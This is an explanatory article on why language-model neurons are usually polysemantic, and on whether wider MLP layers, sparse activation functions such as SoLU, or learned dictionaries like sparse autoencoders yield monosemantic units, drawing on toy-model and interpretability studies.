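# Wider MLP layers and sparse dictionary learning as two ways to obtain monosemantic units

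## What makes a unit monosemantic, and why are most neurons not?

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain those predictions through the internal parts that produce them, and the smallest obvious part is the neuron. The predictions would be far easier to explain if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, but few neurons in language models do. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher who sees it active learns little about the text.

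Researchers have tried to obtain monosemantic units in two ways. One is to change the model before training, by giving it more neurons or letting only a few be active at a time, in the hope that each neuron will specialise. The other is to leave the model as it is and train a second, larger set of units to describe its internal activity. Judging either method requires knowing what a neuron computes and how to tell whether it does only one job.

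### What a neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix of in-weights, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the outcome by a matrix of out-weights. Leaving out constant terms:

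$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

A neuron is one coordinate of the middle vector, $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$, where $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes each neuron by two vectors. The in-vector (a row of $W_{\text{in}}$) determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the neuron adds its out-vector (a column of $W_{\text{out}}$) to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

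Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the layer has three neurons, and $x = (2, 1)$. Let the in-vectors be $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their dot products with $x$ are 2, −1 and 1, which ReLU turns into activations of 2, 0 and 1. Let the out-vectors be $(0, 1)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$. The second neuron has activation 0, so its out-vector contributes nothing, and the layer adds $2\cdot(0,1) + 1\cdot(1,-1) = (1, 1)$ to the residual stream.

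Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are computed separately from the input. Because this product can be positive or negative, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that there is a reason to look at neurons rather than other directions in the same space, which is that the nonlinearity makes the neurons' axes special. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, have no nonlinearity of their own, so someone could rotate all of them, apply the inverse rotation to the weights that follow, and have an identical model with different coordinates. This doesn't work with ReLU, because rotating a vector before ReLU and rotating it back afterwards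 can change the result. For example, ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If $(1, -1)$ is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. Elhage and colleagues call axes of this kind a privileged basis. A privileged basis is a reason to hope that a model's representations line up with its neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they do.

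### Features, and neurons that mix them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as past tense or sentiment. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and worked with one on which, roughly, a feature is whatever a sufficiently large network would give a neuron of its own. This definition assumes that large networks have neurons dedicated to single features, so it is a poor basis for testing whether they do. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of a representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, and they allow that some features match no human concept. Much of the literature also uses "feature" for the units of a learned dictionary. "Latent" is a safer name for those units, because a given latent may not match a feature of the model.

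A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that neurons in a random sample of 50 from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model made by Anthropic, also typically activated in multiple unrelated contexts. Polysemanticity occurs outside language models too. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it in machine learning to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons, and notes that neuroscientists usually call it mixed selectivity.

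Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, though the two are easily confused. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three features share a two-dimensional space, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. All three features can therefore be read without error when they occur one at a time. But if all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present. Superposition is therefore useful only when the features rarely occur together.

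Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues take two features, each on its own neuron, and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back separates the features perfectly.

### Why neurons mix features

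Several things can make a neuron polysemantic, and they differ in what they imply about adding neurons.

The best-known cause of polysemanticity is a shortage of neurons. Text has a great many features, each of them rare, while a layer has a limited number of neurons, so sharing neurons between features can greatly reduce error. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of storing two independent yes-or-no features, each present with probability $p$, in a single number. Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of $p$. Storing both with opposite signs gives an expected error of $2p^2$, because a ReLU readout is wrong only when both are present. For features that occur one time in a hundred, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. In the small synthetic networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, neurons shift from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features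 become rarer, and both kinds can exist in the same network. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) examines the same benefit for statistically independent features, where no hidden connection could explain why they share a neuron. If a shortage of neurons were the only cause, a wide enough layer would eliminate polysemanticity.

Training can also produce mixed neurons by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. In this case, called incidental polysemanticity, a neuron happens to start out responding more strongly to two features, and training never separates them. Bereska and Gavves list a related hypothesis, that noise during training spreads a feature over several neurons, so those neurons each represent more than one feature. Such accidents are possible because the loss (the error that training minimises) may be the same with or without them. In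 *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained toy networks with 1,024 neurons for 512 features. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. On this account, width helps, but so does anything that steers training towards solutions with more monosemantic neurons.

The third possibility is less promising for wide layers. Bricken and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-token prediction, can be lower when a neuron represents two features imprecisely than when it represents one precisely. Training a language model could then produce mixed neurons even when features don't have to share them, and experiments on toy networks with a different loss would not have revealed this effect.

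### Two ways to get more units

Both remedies respond to these causes by supplying more units than the model would ordinarily have. They differ in when the extra units arrive.

A designer can build monosemantic units in before training by widening the MLP layer, and can add an activation function that keeps most neurons inactive on any one token. The units are then the model's own neurons, so an explanation that refers to them refers to something the model computes with, even if the explanation is wrong in other ways. This approach requires training a new model, which may predict text less well or cost more to run.

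Alternatively, a researcher can learn the units from a model that is already trained, which is a large practical advantage. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to reconstruct a model's activations using only a few latents at a time. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In both cases, the latents describe the model but are not parts of it, so a latent can be easy to interpret and still describe the model incorrectly.

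Bricken and colleagues tried each approach on its own and in combination. In every case, success means that the new units are more monosemantic than ordinary neurons, and whether they are depends a good deal on how one measures monosemanticity.

### How to tell whether a unit is clean

With a complete list of the features, the measurement is simple. Jermyn and colleagues switch on one feature at a time and record how strongly neuron $i$ responds to each. Writing $h_i(F_j)$ for its response to feature $j$, they compute

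$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\, h_i(F_j))}$$

with a tiny constant in the denominator so that a neuron that never activates causes no division by zero. A neuron that responds to one feature only scores 1. A neuron that responds equally to four scores 0.25. They count a neuron as monosemantic above 0.999, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. The ratio works in their networks because they generated the 512 features themselves. For a model trained on real text no such list exists, so every other measure relies on a judge, human or machine, who looks at texts and decides whether they belong together.

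The quickest method is to collect the texts that activate a unit most strongly and read them. It is also the easiest to fool. Imagine a neuron that is active on 1,000 tokens of a sample, distributed as follows:

| Activation | Tokens | Oven temperatures | Flight numbers | Latin verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 180 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 0 to 4 | 800 | 80 | 400 | 320 |

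The top 20 examples are all oven temperatures, so someone who reads only those will report an oven-temperature neuron. Over the whole activation range, oven temperatures make up 19 per cent of the tokens. Strong activations matter more, since a neuron adds its out-vector in proportion to its activation, but weighting each token by the midpoint of its band raises the share only to about 31 per cent.

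Bricken and colleagues had run into this problem in their own earlier work, so they sampled from the whole range of each unit's activations, divided into 11 equal intervals between zero and the unit's maximum. One of them scored samples from each interval without knowing whether they came from a neuron or an SAE latent. The rubric covered the annotator's confidence in an explanation, its specificity, and how well it matched the unit's activations and effect on the output. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The median for latents was 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is hard to dismiss, although it rests on one annotator and 412 scored intervals.

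Learned units are also less specific at low activations. For example, one latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 98 per cent of the tokens where the latent's activation exceeds 5, but only 25 per cent of those where it is barely active.

A comparison between neurons and latents can depend on which activations are sampled. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoder latents in Google's open model Gemma 3 4B using the sort test, which goes back to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and measures whether a judge can tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons scored about as well as latents on the strongest activations, but clearly worse on samples from the full distribution. Which result matters depends on what a researcher does with the weak activations. Someone who sets them to zero can reasonably judge neurons by the strong ones,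 but is then explaining a pruned layer and has to show separately that it still behaves like the original.

Reading examples by hand is too slow for thousands of units, so most recent work uses a language model instead. An AutoInterp score measures how well a description of a unit predicts which texts activate it. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues use, GPT-4o-mini reads the texts that most strongly activate a neuron and writes a description. It then receives 20 new texts, ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not, and sorts them using only the description. The score is the average accuracy over 100 random neurons, and guessing gives 0.5. Neurons in a small, ordinary transformer trained on children's stories scored 0.565. The ten activating texts are sampled with a higher chance of selection for stronger activations, so compared with the 11-interval method, this version favors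 neurons whose strongest activations fit a single description. Bricken and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to predict the strength of each activation on examples that included the whole range. AutoInterp scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the protocols match.

These scores also depend on the description. A poor description lowers the score of a clean unit, and an accurate one can give a mixed unit a high score. For example, the description "oven temperatures, flight numbers or Latin verse" would let a judge do well on the invented neuron above. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes dropping the description and testing directly whether a judge can tell activating texts from the rest. This avoids the problem of poor descriptions, but a judge who has seen enough examples could still memorize the mixture of things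 a unit responds to.

Shared spelling can make related responses look unrelated. A neuron that activates on both "river bank" and "financial bank" looks polysemantic to a judge who sorts by meaning, but it may be responding only to the word "bank", before the model has worked out which sense applies. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that shared word forms account for most of what standard metrics register as superposition, and that only a small remainder is genuine. Shared spelling can't explain why a neuron responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text, so it doesn't account for all polysemanticity. But it can make a count of polysemantic neurons too high, just as reading only the top activations can make it too low.

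## Does a wider layer have more monosemantic neurons?

In small networks with features that experimenters invented, a wider layer has more monosemantic neurons, but not necessarily a larger proportion of them among all its neurons. There is little evidence from networks trained on real data, and most of it comes from image models. Invented features are a good place to start because researchers can use them to measure monosemanticity without a judge.

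### Recovering 512 features from 64 numbers

Jermyn and colleagues designed their toy networks so that they could vary the number of neurons while keeping everything else fixed. Each input begins as a list of 512 numbers, one per feature. Each number is usually zero, meaning the feature is absent, but with probability 1/64 it takes a random value between 0 and 1, so about eight features are present at a time. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 numbers into 64, and the network's main task is to recover the original 512 from those. The compression imitates a language model, whose residual stream has far fewer dimensions than text has features.

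The network is a single MLP layer, usually with ReLU. Each neuron has a bias, a constant added to its input before ReLU. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the true features.

The 1,024-neuron networks reached the same loss at every learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights), but they learned very different solutions. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the 0.999 threshold. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how those networks solved the task. Having twice as many neurons as features made the monosemantic solution possible, but the loss did not favour it over the others.

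The biases gave the researchers a way to influence whether neurons became monosemantic. Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias makes sense for a neuron that responds to one feature, because 512 features in 64 dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so each one leaks a little into the readings for the others. With a negative bias, the neuron activates only on large readings and not on small ones, which are probably leakage.

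Jermyn and colleagues started every bias near −1. At that value no neuron activates on any input, and training cannot begin because an inactive ReLU has zero gradient. They therefore slowly pulled the biases towards zero, so that neurons began to activate one after another and could then train normally. They stopped this for the second half of training so that the final network would minimise only the original loss. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before. Penalising large activations, the more usual method, gave similar monosemanticity at a slightly higher loss.

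If the biases rise faster than the network learns, they pass through the useful range too early and the neurons end up polysemantic. On a harder task, in which the network had to output the absolute difference between two sets of features, starting the biases negative was not enough. The pull on them also had to be slower, or the learning rate higher. The more monosemantic networks also had lower loss on that task, so the exact tie in loss between monosemantic and polysemantic solutions is specific to the easier task.

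### What happened when they widened the layer

Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 16 to more than 1,000 neurons. The loss fell as they added neurons until there were more neurons than features, then barely changed. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising past that point, and in the widest networks it was still rising late in training, long after the loss had levelled off.

With a negative initial bias, the share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at about one neuron per feature and declined in wider layers. At 1,024 neurons, between 30 and 50 per cent of the layer was monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would raise the share in the widest networks, so the peak may partly reflect when they stopped training.

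For understanding the network, the number of features that have their own neuron matters more than the share of neurons that are monosemantic. The number rises with width, even though the share falls. There are only 512 features, so a layer of 1,024 neurons cannot give every neuron a new one. Many of the leftover neurons have small weights and contribute little to the output, so someone studying the network could mostly ignore them.

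Comparing zero and negative initial biases supports the explanation that polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons. With up to 128 neurons, a negative initial bias made no visible difference to the loss. With 256, 384 and 512 neurons it made the loss slightly worse, and with more than 512 it made the loss better. This suggests that mixing features is useful when neurons are scarce and slightly harmful when they are not. Jermyn and colleagues hold this view only weakly, and the networks with zero initial bias that reached the same loss show that training can leave features mixed even when mixing doesn't lower the loss.

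Some of the extra monosemantic neurons go to features that already have one. Each ReLU neuron allows one bend in the curve that relates input strength to output, so a second neuron gives a better fit. For example, suppose a neuron activates once its feature is stronger than 0.4, which is about where the cut-off fell in these networks, and has an out-weight of 1.9. At strength 0.8 the output is $1.9 \times 0.4 = 0.76$, which is close to the correct value, but at strength 1 it is 1.14, which is too high. A second neuron with a cut-off of 0.8 and an out-weight of −0.9 subtracts 0.18 at strength 1, which brings the output to 0.96. The out-weights here are invented, but Jermyn and colleagues found this two-neuron arrangement in their networks.

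Widening the layer stops helping when too many features are present at once. As the researchers made features more common and the number present at once approached 64, the 1,024-neuron networks became steadily more polysemantic. At about 128, almost no monosemantic neurons were left, even though there were still two neurons per feature. By then, compressing the features into 64 input numbers has lost too much information to tell which features are present, and a wider layer cannot recover it.

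### The 65 neurons that stay polysemantic

Even the most monosemantic networks had some neurons that responded to many features. Their number was slightly higher than the number of input dimensions. With 64 input dimensions there were 65 of these neurons, whatever the learning rate. With 32 dimensions there were 33, and with 128 there were 130, counting neurons with a bias above 0.05.

Jermyn and colleagues examined these 65 neurons together and found that, as a group, they add a small amount to the output for each of the 512 features, in proportion to that feature's strength, with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16. This corrects an error in the monosemantic neurons' outputs. A monosemantic neuron outputs zero below its cut-off, but a weak input sometimes comes from a real feature, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. The 65 neurons' positive biases keep them mostly in the range where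 ReLU changes nothing, so together they behave almost like a plain matrix.

The ideal matrix would be the identity, which returns each feature unchanged. But the features reach the network as only 64 numbers, so the best available substitute is a matrix of rank 64, which has only 64 independent directions. About 64 neurons are enough to build it, and more would add nothing. The slopes fit this account. If the matrix is close to a projection onto 64 directions, its diagonal entries sum to about 64, which averages 0.125 over 512 features, near the middle of the measured range. Jermyn and colleagues don't know why there is always at least one more neuron than the input dimension.

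These neurons are polysemantic by any measure, but they can be fully explained if they are treated as a group. If real MLP layers kept a similar block, it would take up a quarter of a layer with four neurons per residual-stream dimension, but only about 3 per cent of a layer with 32. This is a large extrapolation from a toy task, and a real layer may not need such a block because a transformer's residual stream already carries the input past the MLP.

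### Why random sparse connections did not make width cheap

Doubling the number of neurons in a layer doubles its weights and computation. Jermyn and colleagues hoped to avoid the extra computation by removing connections. If a layer has twice as many neurons but each keeps only half its connections, the number of multiplications stays the same. They chose which connections to keep at random before training and kept the same selection throughout.

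Even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably, and ordinary dense layers did better for the same computation. The researchers report no cause, but it may be that the random compression spreads every feature over all 64 inputs, so a neuron needs to read all of them to separate its own feature from the leakage of the others. If a neuron reads along the direction of its own feature, and the directions are random in 64 dimensions, another feature at full strength contributes about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, to the reading. Seven other features at random strengths together contribute about 0.19. If the neuron has only a random 16 of the 64 connections, the leakage relative to its own feature doubles to about 0.38, which is close to the cut-off of 0.4 and not far below the average strength of a real feature, 0.5.

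Random connections also cause problems on the output side. A monosemantic neuron can affect its feature's output only if the two are connected, and random selection may have removed that connection. Sparse connections don't have to cause either problem, since a method that chooses which connections to keep, as newer work does, could avoid both.

### Two features on one neuron by accident

The networks trained at low learning rates had room for monosemantic neurons but didn't develop them. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied one way this can happen, called incidental polysemanticity, in which features overlap by chance. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, analyses the mechanism in a simple network.

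The network has $n$ features and $m \geq n$ hidden units. Each input contains one feature, which the network is trained to reproduce. The same weights lead into and out of the hidden layer, a ReLU acts only on the output, and a penalty discourages non-zero hidden activations. At the start, each feature has small random weights to every hidden unit. Training pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same fixed amount. If the upward push is 0.1 times the weight and the downward push is 0.01, a weight of 0.15 grows at a rate of 0.005 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate. The large weights grow and the small ones vanish until each feature has one unit left, typically the one to which it had the largest initial weight.

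How many features end up on the same unit? The initial weights are random, so each of the $m$ units is equally likely to be a given feature's favourite. Whatever unit feature $i$ favours, the chance that feature $j$ favours the same one is $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of pairs that collide is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

This agrees with the count in the preliminary report. When two features collide on a unit and their weights have the same sign, they interfere with each other, and training removes at least one of them from the unit. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative, so the ReLU on the output removes the interference and both features stay. Half of the collisions are of this second kind, so a layer with $n$ features and $m$ hidden units ends up with roughly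 $n^2/4m$ polysemantic units. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units, and the counts followed the formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic units at a width of 256 and 4 at a width of 4,096.

For 512 features, the number in the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues, the formula gives:

| Hidden units | Units per feature | Expected colliding pairs | Expected to stay together |
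|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 256 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 128 | 64 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| 131,072 | 256 | 1 | 0.5 |

Width helps, but slowly. Doubling the layer halves the number of collisions, and reaching an average of one collision takes 256 units per feature. A layer has enough neurons once it has as many as there are features, but chance collisions continue until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses the same square in a proof about sparse autoencoders, assuming at least $n^2$ hidden units to guarantee that each of $n$ features starts with its own unit. That many units is sufficient for the proof but may be far more than training needs in practice.

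There are good reasons not to apply the table to a language model. A reader of the preliminary report objected that the result depends on never showing the network two features together, and predicted that collisions would mostly disappear if features occurred independently. A coauthor agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely appear together in practice. The lasting collisions also require a hidden unit that can take negative values, which a gated neuron can do but an ordinary ReLU neuron cannot. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that context could also distinguish two features that share a neuron, which would make the sharing harmless without negative values.

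The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues offer a rough check of the formula, since about eight features are active at a time and the hidden layer uses ReLU. For 1,024 neurons the formula predicts 64 lasting collisions, but the best of those networks had essentially none. The collision count therefore applies to one kind of training rather than to training in general, and a good learning rate or starting bias can reduce collisions more than a very large increase in width. The preliminary report proposes repairing a mixed neuron by duplicating it, halving the out-weights, adding a little noise to each copy and training briefly, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

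It is hard to tell how much of the polysemanticity in real models is accidental because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to several features looks the same whatever the cause. To show that a layer holds more features than neurons, someone has to recover that larger number of features from it, and labels on individual neurons cannot establish this.

### Extra neurons and rare features

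Toy networks have a fixed number of features, so a wide enough layer runs out of new ones to represent. Text may have no practical limit. A few of its features are very common and many are rare, so a wider layer can use its new neurons for rare features it didn't represent before, while some of the features it already represented still share neurons.

Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, provide a way to reason about this. They treat a layer's dimensions as a budget and ask what fraction of a dimension each feature receives. If $W_i$ is the vector that represents feature $i$ across the neurons, its capacity is

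$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions along one shared dimension have capacity 1/2 each. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of neurons.

At the lowest loss, a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares capacity. Otherwise, moving some from one feature to another would reduce the loss further. Very important features reach the maximum capacity of 1 before the benefit of adding more falls to that common level, so each has a dimension to itself. For very unimportant features, even the first bit of capacity helps less than that, so the network doesn't represent them, and only the features in between share capacity.

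Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. Let $v_i$ be the importance of feature $i$, $\lambda$ the price of capacity, and $\kappa$ the kurtosis of the features, which is higher when they are rare. For $\kappa$ above 3, the network ignores features with $v_i$ below $2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$, gives a full dimension to those above $\lambda$, and in between assigns

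$$C_i = \frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i/\lambda - 2}{\kappa-3}$$

Suppose that importance falls as $1/i$, so the hundredth feature matters a hundredth as much as the first, and that $\kappa$ is 21, which fits features present about one time in twelve. Features then share dimensions if their importance is between $\lambda/10$ and $\lambda$. With 100 dimensions, $\lambda$ settles at a value where about 39 features have a dimension each, the next 350 or so share the other 61, and the network ignores the rest. With 200 dimensions, about 78 features have their own and about 700 share the remaining 122. The wider layer gives twice as many features their own dimension, but the same proportion of its capacity goes to shared features. That proportion stays the same at every width until the list of features runs out.

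The example treats rarer features as less important, a step that Scherlis and colleagues do not take. In their solution, all features are equally frequent and differ only in importance. The step is reasonable because a rare feature affects the average loss less often. Capacity also applies to directions rather than neurons, so features with capacity 1 can still share neurons if their directions don't align with the neurons' axes.

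Jermyn and colleagues found a result consistent with this when they made some features far more frequent than the rest. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising well after the loss had flattened. They suspect that the network was still learning the rarest features, each of which gained a neuron but barely changed the loss. They used 512 features. If text has many more, a layer wide enough to give each feature its own neuron may be impractical.

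### Width in networks trained on real data

The oldest direct test of width comes from image recognition. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, from 256 units to 768. (Each unit applies one learned filter at every position in the image.) They trained the widened network to classify scenes, then compared the areas where each unit responded most strongly with areas people had marked as objects, parts, textures and other concepts. A unit counted as a detector if the two areas overlapped enough for some concept. The researchers then counted how many different concepts the layer detected.

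The wider layer had many more detectors and covered more concepts, at nearly the same accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of concepts. Bau and colleagues suggested that AlexNet may be unable to separate concepts any further, or that scene classification may not benefit from more of them. Their list of concepts may also have been too short, since a unit that detects something outside the list is not counted.

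The levelling-off resembles the toy result, in which extra neurons stop representing new features once every feature has a neuron. But the experiment gives little evidence about whether individual units were monosemantic. Bau and colleagues kept only the best-matching concept for each unit, so a unit that responded to both lamps and horses could count as a lamp detector. They also used only the top 0.5 per cent of each unit's activations, which leaves out what the unit responds to more weakly. And they removed the network's later fully connected layers when they widened it, so width was not the only change. A later version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), adds a network in which every convolutional layer except the first is three times as wide, and reports many more detected concepts in the widened layers.

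Six years later, a much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), found no benefit from scale. The researchers had expected that bigger models might be easier to interpret, partly because they could give more units to single features. They tested nine models with more than 1,900 online participants. Each participant saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing gives 50 per cent. With natural images as examples, participants scored about 80 per cent for every model, most differences between models were not significant, and the newest designs did somewhat worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest in the comparison.

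The study by Zimmermann and colleagues is weaker evidence about width than its title suggests. Only one pair of models, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, was included mainly to compare widths, and the others also differ in depth, design or training data. The main test used the images with the most extreme activations, where mixed units look most interpretable, and scores fell sharply when the researchers made the choice harder. The study does rule out the idea that units become easier to interpret as models improve for other reasons.

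Neurons may even become less monosemantic as language models grow. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) reports this pattern after scoring 1,000 random neurons in models of several sizes on features such as the language of a text. A larger model has more neurons, but it also has a wider residual stream and probably represents more features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MLP width either. The closest thing to a test of width on text is a set of AutoInterp scores for dense language models with width multipliers (neurons per residual-stream dimension) of 1, 4 and 32. These are best read alongside the scores of equally wide layers that let only a few neurons fire.

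*Everyone Was Right* (2026) varies the hidden width of small ReLU networks that learn an artificial language, and finds that information about individual items and about their class shares fewer directions in wider layers. This would be expected if width relieves superposition, but it doesn't show that either kind of information is localized in particular neurons.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) examined neurons directly, in networks where width was not a constraint. The networks had 4,096 neurons and learned to predict a number from inputs that fell into 25 clusters, each with its own rule, so there were more than 160 neurons per cluster. A neuron counted as specialised if its in-weights lined up closely with the directions that matter for one cluster, and as monosemantic if more than half of its activation energy (its mean squared activation)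 also came from that cluster, a far looser standard than 0.999. With ReLU, 3,879 neurons did nearly all the computation. About 16 per cent of them were specialised and two thirds of those were monosemantic, so only about one in ten met both standards.

Changing the activation function made more difference than the extra width. With ReGLU, a gated version of ReLU, only 406 neurons accounted for nearly all of the layer's computation, and about 42 per cent of them were both specialised and monosemantic. The number of neurons that met both standards fell from roughly 400 to 170, but there were far fewer mixed neurons left to explain.

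## Can an activation function make neurons specialise?

ReGLU left fewer mixed neurons than ReLU, but it wasn't designed to do so. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) is an activation function designed to make neurons specialise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic trained transformers with it, the largest with about 50 billion parameters (*Softmax Linear Units*, 2022). The models predicted text as well as ordinary ones, and at most sizes people could interpret many more of their neurons. But part of this improvement was probably only apparent, because features still seem to have shared neurons through activations too weak for people to notice.

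### How SoLU favours single neurons

Most activation functions treat each neuron separately. GeLU, the usual choice in 2022, multiplies a neuron's input $x$ by roughly $\text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that neuron. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the inputs to the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

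The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so one neuron's fraction can grow only if others shrink. Suppose a layer has four neurons with inputs $(4, 1, 4, 1)$. The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, and all four add up to 114.6. Each large input is therefore multiplied by 0.476 and each small one by 0.024, which gives $(1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02)$, or roughly $(2, 0, 2, 0)$. The ratio of the large values to the small ones rises from 4 to about 80.

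With inputs $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, the active neuron's fraction is $54.6/57.6$, or 0.95, so SoLU outputs about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$ and keeps 95 per cent of the vector's length. With inputs $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, every fraction is 1/4, so SoLU outputs $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ and keeps 25 per cent of the length.

These vectors started with different lengths, so a fairer comparison for $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ is $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, which also has length 4. SoLU turns it into $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which has length 1. A feature with its own neuron therefore produces a signal nearly four times as strong as a feature spread evenly over four neurons. This difference favours aligning features with neurons during training.

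The output also grows faster than the input. Raising the active neuron's input from 2 to 4, with the others at zero, multiplies its output by about 2.7. Splitting a feature between neurons reduces this growth.

The effect is much stronger in a layer of realistic size. If 3,071 other neurons have inputs of zero, an input of 4 is multiplied by only 0.017, because the many small exponentials add up. A neuron would need an input of about 11 to keep 95 per cent of it. The softmax is never exactly zero, however, so weak activations become very small without disappearing.

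### What SoLU cost, and how LayerNorm recovered it

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The drop in performance was worse for larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition would explain the drop, since an activation function that discourages features from sharing neurons also removes the benefit of sharing.

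They doubted that companies would accept such a price for models that already cost millions of dollars to train. They recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts a vector's mean from every entry and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation. (It usually also applies a learned scale and shift, which don't affect the argument here.) The complete activation function is then

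$$f(x) = \text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x))$$

To measure the remaining performance penalty, the researchers trained pairs of models, with and without SoLU, ranging from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. They expressed each difference in loss as a ratio of model sizes. For example, a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters that matched an ordinary model with 2 billion would score 2. Every SoLU model scored between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest scored 1.01. In most cases the loss differed by no more than about 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy), out of a total between 1.6 and 3.

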